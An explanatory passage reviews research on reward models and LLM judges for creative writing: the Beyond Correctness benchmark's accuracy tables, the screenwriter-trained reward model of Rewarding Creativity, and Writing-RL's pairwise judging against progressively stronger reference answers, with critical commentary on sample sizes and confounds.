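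Written feedback can explain why a line fails, which a choice between two poems can't. It can also push the model towards an unusual style that a panel of judges would have voted down. But it works only while it stays in the prompt. It also takes months of an expert's time to improve one poet's work, while a reward model can score millions of poems to help train a model for everyone.

### Whether reward models can tell

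Reward models do well on tests in which one answer contains a mistake. To test whether they can also recognise good writing, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,800 pairs of texts for *Beyond Correctness*, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in each pair were meant to be free of objective faults.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious errors. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for creative work fit to publish and 2 for competent but predictable work. A pair went into the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were similar. The scores don't fully separate creative quality from errors, because the rubric's description of a 1 includes answers in the wrong language as well as formulaic ones.

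The test covers eight genres. These are the percentages of pairs on which each reward model gave the right verdict, where guessing would score 50%:

| Reward model | English, all genres | English poetry | Chinese, all genres | Chinese poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B, plain | 46.8 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 18.2 |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 62.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B, plain | 53.1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 63.6 |
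| Skywork Gemma 27B, plain | 46.8 | 36.0 | 51.2 | 81.8 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 7B, reasoning | 56.8 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 14B, reasoning | 62.5 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 90.0 |
| RM-R1 Qwen 7B, reasoning | 81.8 | 92.0 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The plain scorers average 52.7%. AceMath and Skywork Gemma have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out both rows raises the average only to 54.7%. AceMath was built for mathematics, so its failure on poems is unsurprising. The Mistral scorer's 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is well above chance, so the scores from some plain scorers do reflect writing quality a little.

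The three reward models that reason before their verdict average 64.6% over both languages, 12 points above the plain scorers' 52.7%. Ying and colleagues instead compare the 52.7% with 81.8%, the best reasoning model's result in its better language, which gives a gap of 29 points. In English, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model does no better than the plain Mistral scorer. The evidence that reasoning helps therefore comes largely from one model. It beats another of the same size by 25 points, but that lead may have more to do with its starting model than with reasoning.

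Fourteen general-purpose language models, working from written instructions, averaged 53.9% accuracy. The best in English, Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7% without extended reasoning, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1%. Across the fourteen, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The poetry results come from very few pairs, so the large swings between genres could be partly chance. Nearly all the English poetry scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 pairs, and most of the Chinese ones fit 11 pairs. On 11 pairs, a judge who guessed would get between two and nine right about 99% of the time, a range of 18.2% to 81.8%. The abstract gives the same figures for how widely single models vary between genres. The best reasoning model's 92% on English poetry, or 23 pairs out of 25,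 is too high to be luck, but its true accuracy could easily be 75%.

On the English playscripts, the fourteen general-purpose models averaged about 32%, and four of them scored 22% or less. Guessing would have scored higher, so the models seem to share a taste in scripts that differs from the human annotators'. Using the models' judgments to train a scriptwriting model would make its scripts worse by the annotators' standards.

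### Training on the verdicts

The remedy might be a judge trained on the choices of people who know the craft. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, with professional screenwriters choosing the better one in each pair. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, once in each order. The team kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. Only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed, so Gemini often either disagreed with the screenwriters or changed its verdict when the order changed.

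The new reward model first learned to imitate those analyses. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on pairs where several leading models had agreed. Confident mistakes counted three times as much as confident correct verdicts, to keep training from focusing on pairs the model already judged correctly.

The reward model agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 new pairs, which is much better than guessing but still wrong about one time in three. The team used it to train a 72-billion-parameter story model and reports that the model's stories beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's in overall quality. The team had already trained the story model on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so the result can't be credited to the reward model alone.

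*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used an existing language model, Qwen-Plus, as the judge when training a model to write long articles and stories. The judge compares each new answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy's answer always comes second. This makes winning harder if the judge favours the first position, and it avoids a second comparison in the other order.

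The quality of the reference matters a great deal. These are scores on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had supervised fine-tuning:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7 |
| Judge grades each answer by itself | 84.5 |
| Judge compares it with the model's own earlier answer | 86.8 |
| Judge compares it with Qwen-Plus's answer | 87.0 |
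| Judge compares it with the best answer available | 82.5 |

When Lei and colleagues trained a model to compete against the best reference answer, it did worse than with no further training, because it won too rarely to learn what a winning answer looks like. They therefore started each prompt with a weak reference answer and moved to a stronger one whenever the model won. This raised the average score on three writing tests from 82.2 to 84.5.

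Further supervised fine-tuning on high-quality references for the same prompts gave 82.0, slightly less than no further training. The references were therefore more useful for comparison with the model's own answers than as examples to copy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, and its score on a creative writing test rose from 77.7 to 82.7.

Language models gave all of these scores, but none came from the model that gave the rewards during training. Using DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen-Plus as the training judge produced almost the same gains, so the policy probably hadn't just learned the preferences of one judge. It could still have learned preferences that language models share, as they seem to share preferences about playscripts. Lei and colleagues also had people compare answers to 100 prompts, and they preferred answers from the models trained on comparisons over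 those from the best supervised models.
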